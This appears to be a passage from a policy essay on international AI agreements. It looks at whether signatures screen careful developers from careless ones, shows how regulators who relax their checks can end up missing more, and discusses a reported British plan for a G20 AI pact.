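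These precautions are useless if the limit is above what every signatory planned to do. Developers could file their plans for the next two years with a neutral body before negotiators choose a limit, and the difference between the plans and the limit would measure the agreement's depth. Developers would have a motive to exaggerate, since an inflated plan makes later restraint look generous. Chip orders and electricity contracts would be a useful check on the plans, because companies sign them long in advance and have to pay for them.

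### Is screening enough?

An agreement that only sorts developers could still be worth having. Regulators have few inspectors with the necessary skills, and they can use a list of companies that accept outside scrutiny to decide where to look first. The European Commission already uses its code this way. It has said developers that do not sign can expect more requests for information about how they comply. Customers and insurers could use the same list, which would give companies that want their business a reason to qualify.

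Signing an AI agreement is strong evidence that a company is careful only if careless companies are much less likely to sign. If nine out of ten careful companies sign and eight out of ten careless ones do too, a signature barely helps distinguish them. When signing requires nothing of a company and brings publicity, such as a photograph with the president, careless companies have little reason to refuse.

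Even a list of signatories that sorts companies well can do harm if it leads regulators to relax their checks too much. Suppose that four in every 20 developers would run a dangerous system in secret, but only two in every 20 signatories would. A regulator whose normal checks catch 80 per cent of these systems would miss an average of 0.8 in an unsorted group of 20 developers. If it trusts the signatories and reduces its checks until they catch only half, it will miss an average of one per 20 signatories, which is more than in the unsorted group even though signatories are safer. The regulator can avoid this by moving only some of its inspectors elsewhere, but that is hard to defend to a minister who has already announced that the problem is solved.

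Britain may soon have to choose between an AI agreement that screens states and one that constrains them. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, summarising a Politico report, says the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate an AI "pact" by a summit in Manchester in November 2027. One senior figure familiar with the discussions described the approach as almost a coalition of the willing.

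Such a coalition would be easier to form than one that included reluctant states, and Downs and colleagues would expect it to accept stricter rules. But a pact of willing middle powers would leave out most of the companies whose systems worry them, unless those companies needed access to members' markets badly enough to accept the rules. Burnham will need American and Chinese agreement to get further. Their signatures would be worth more if the text stopped at least one of them from doing something it had planned.
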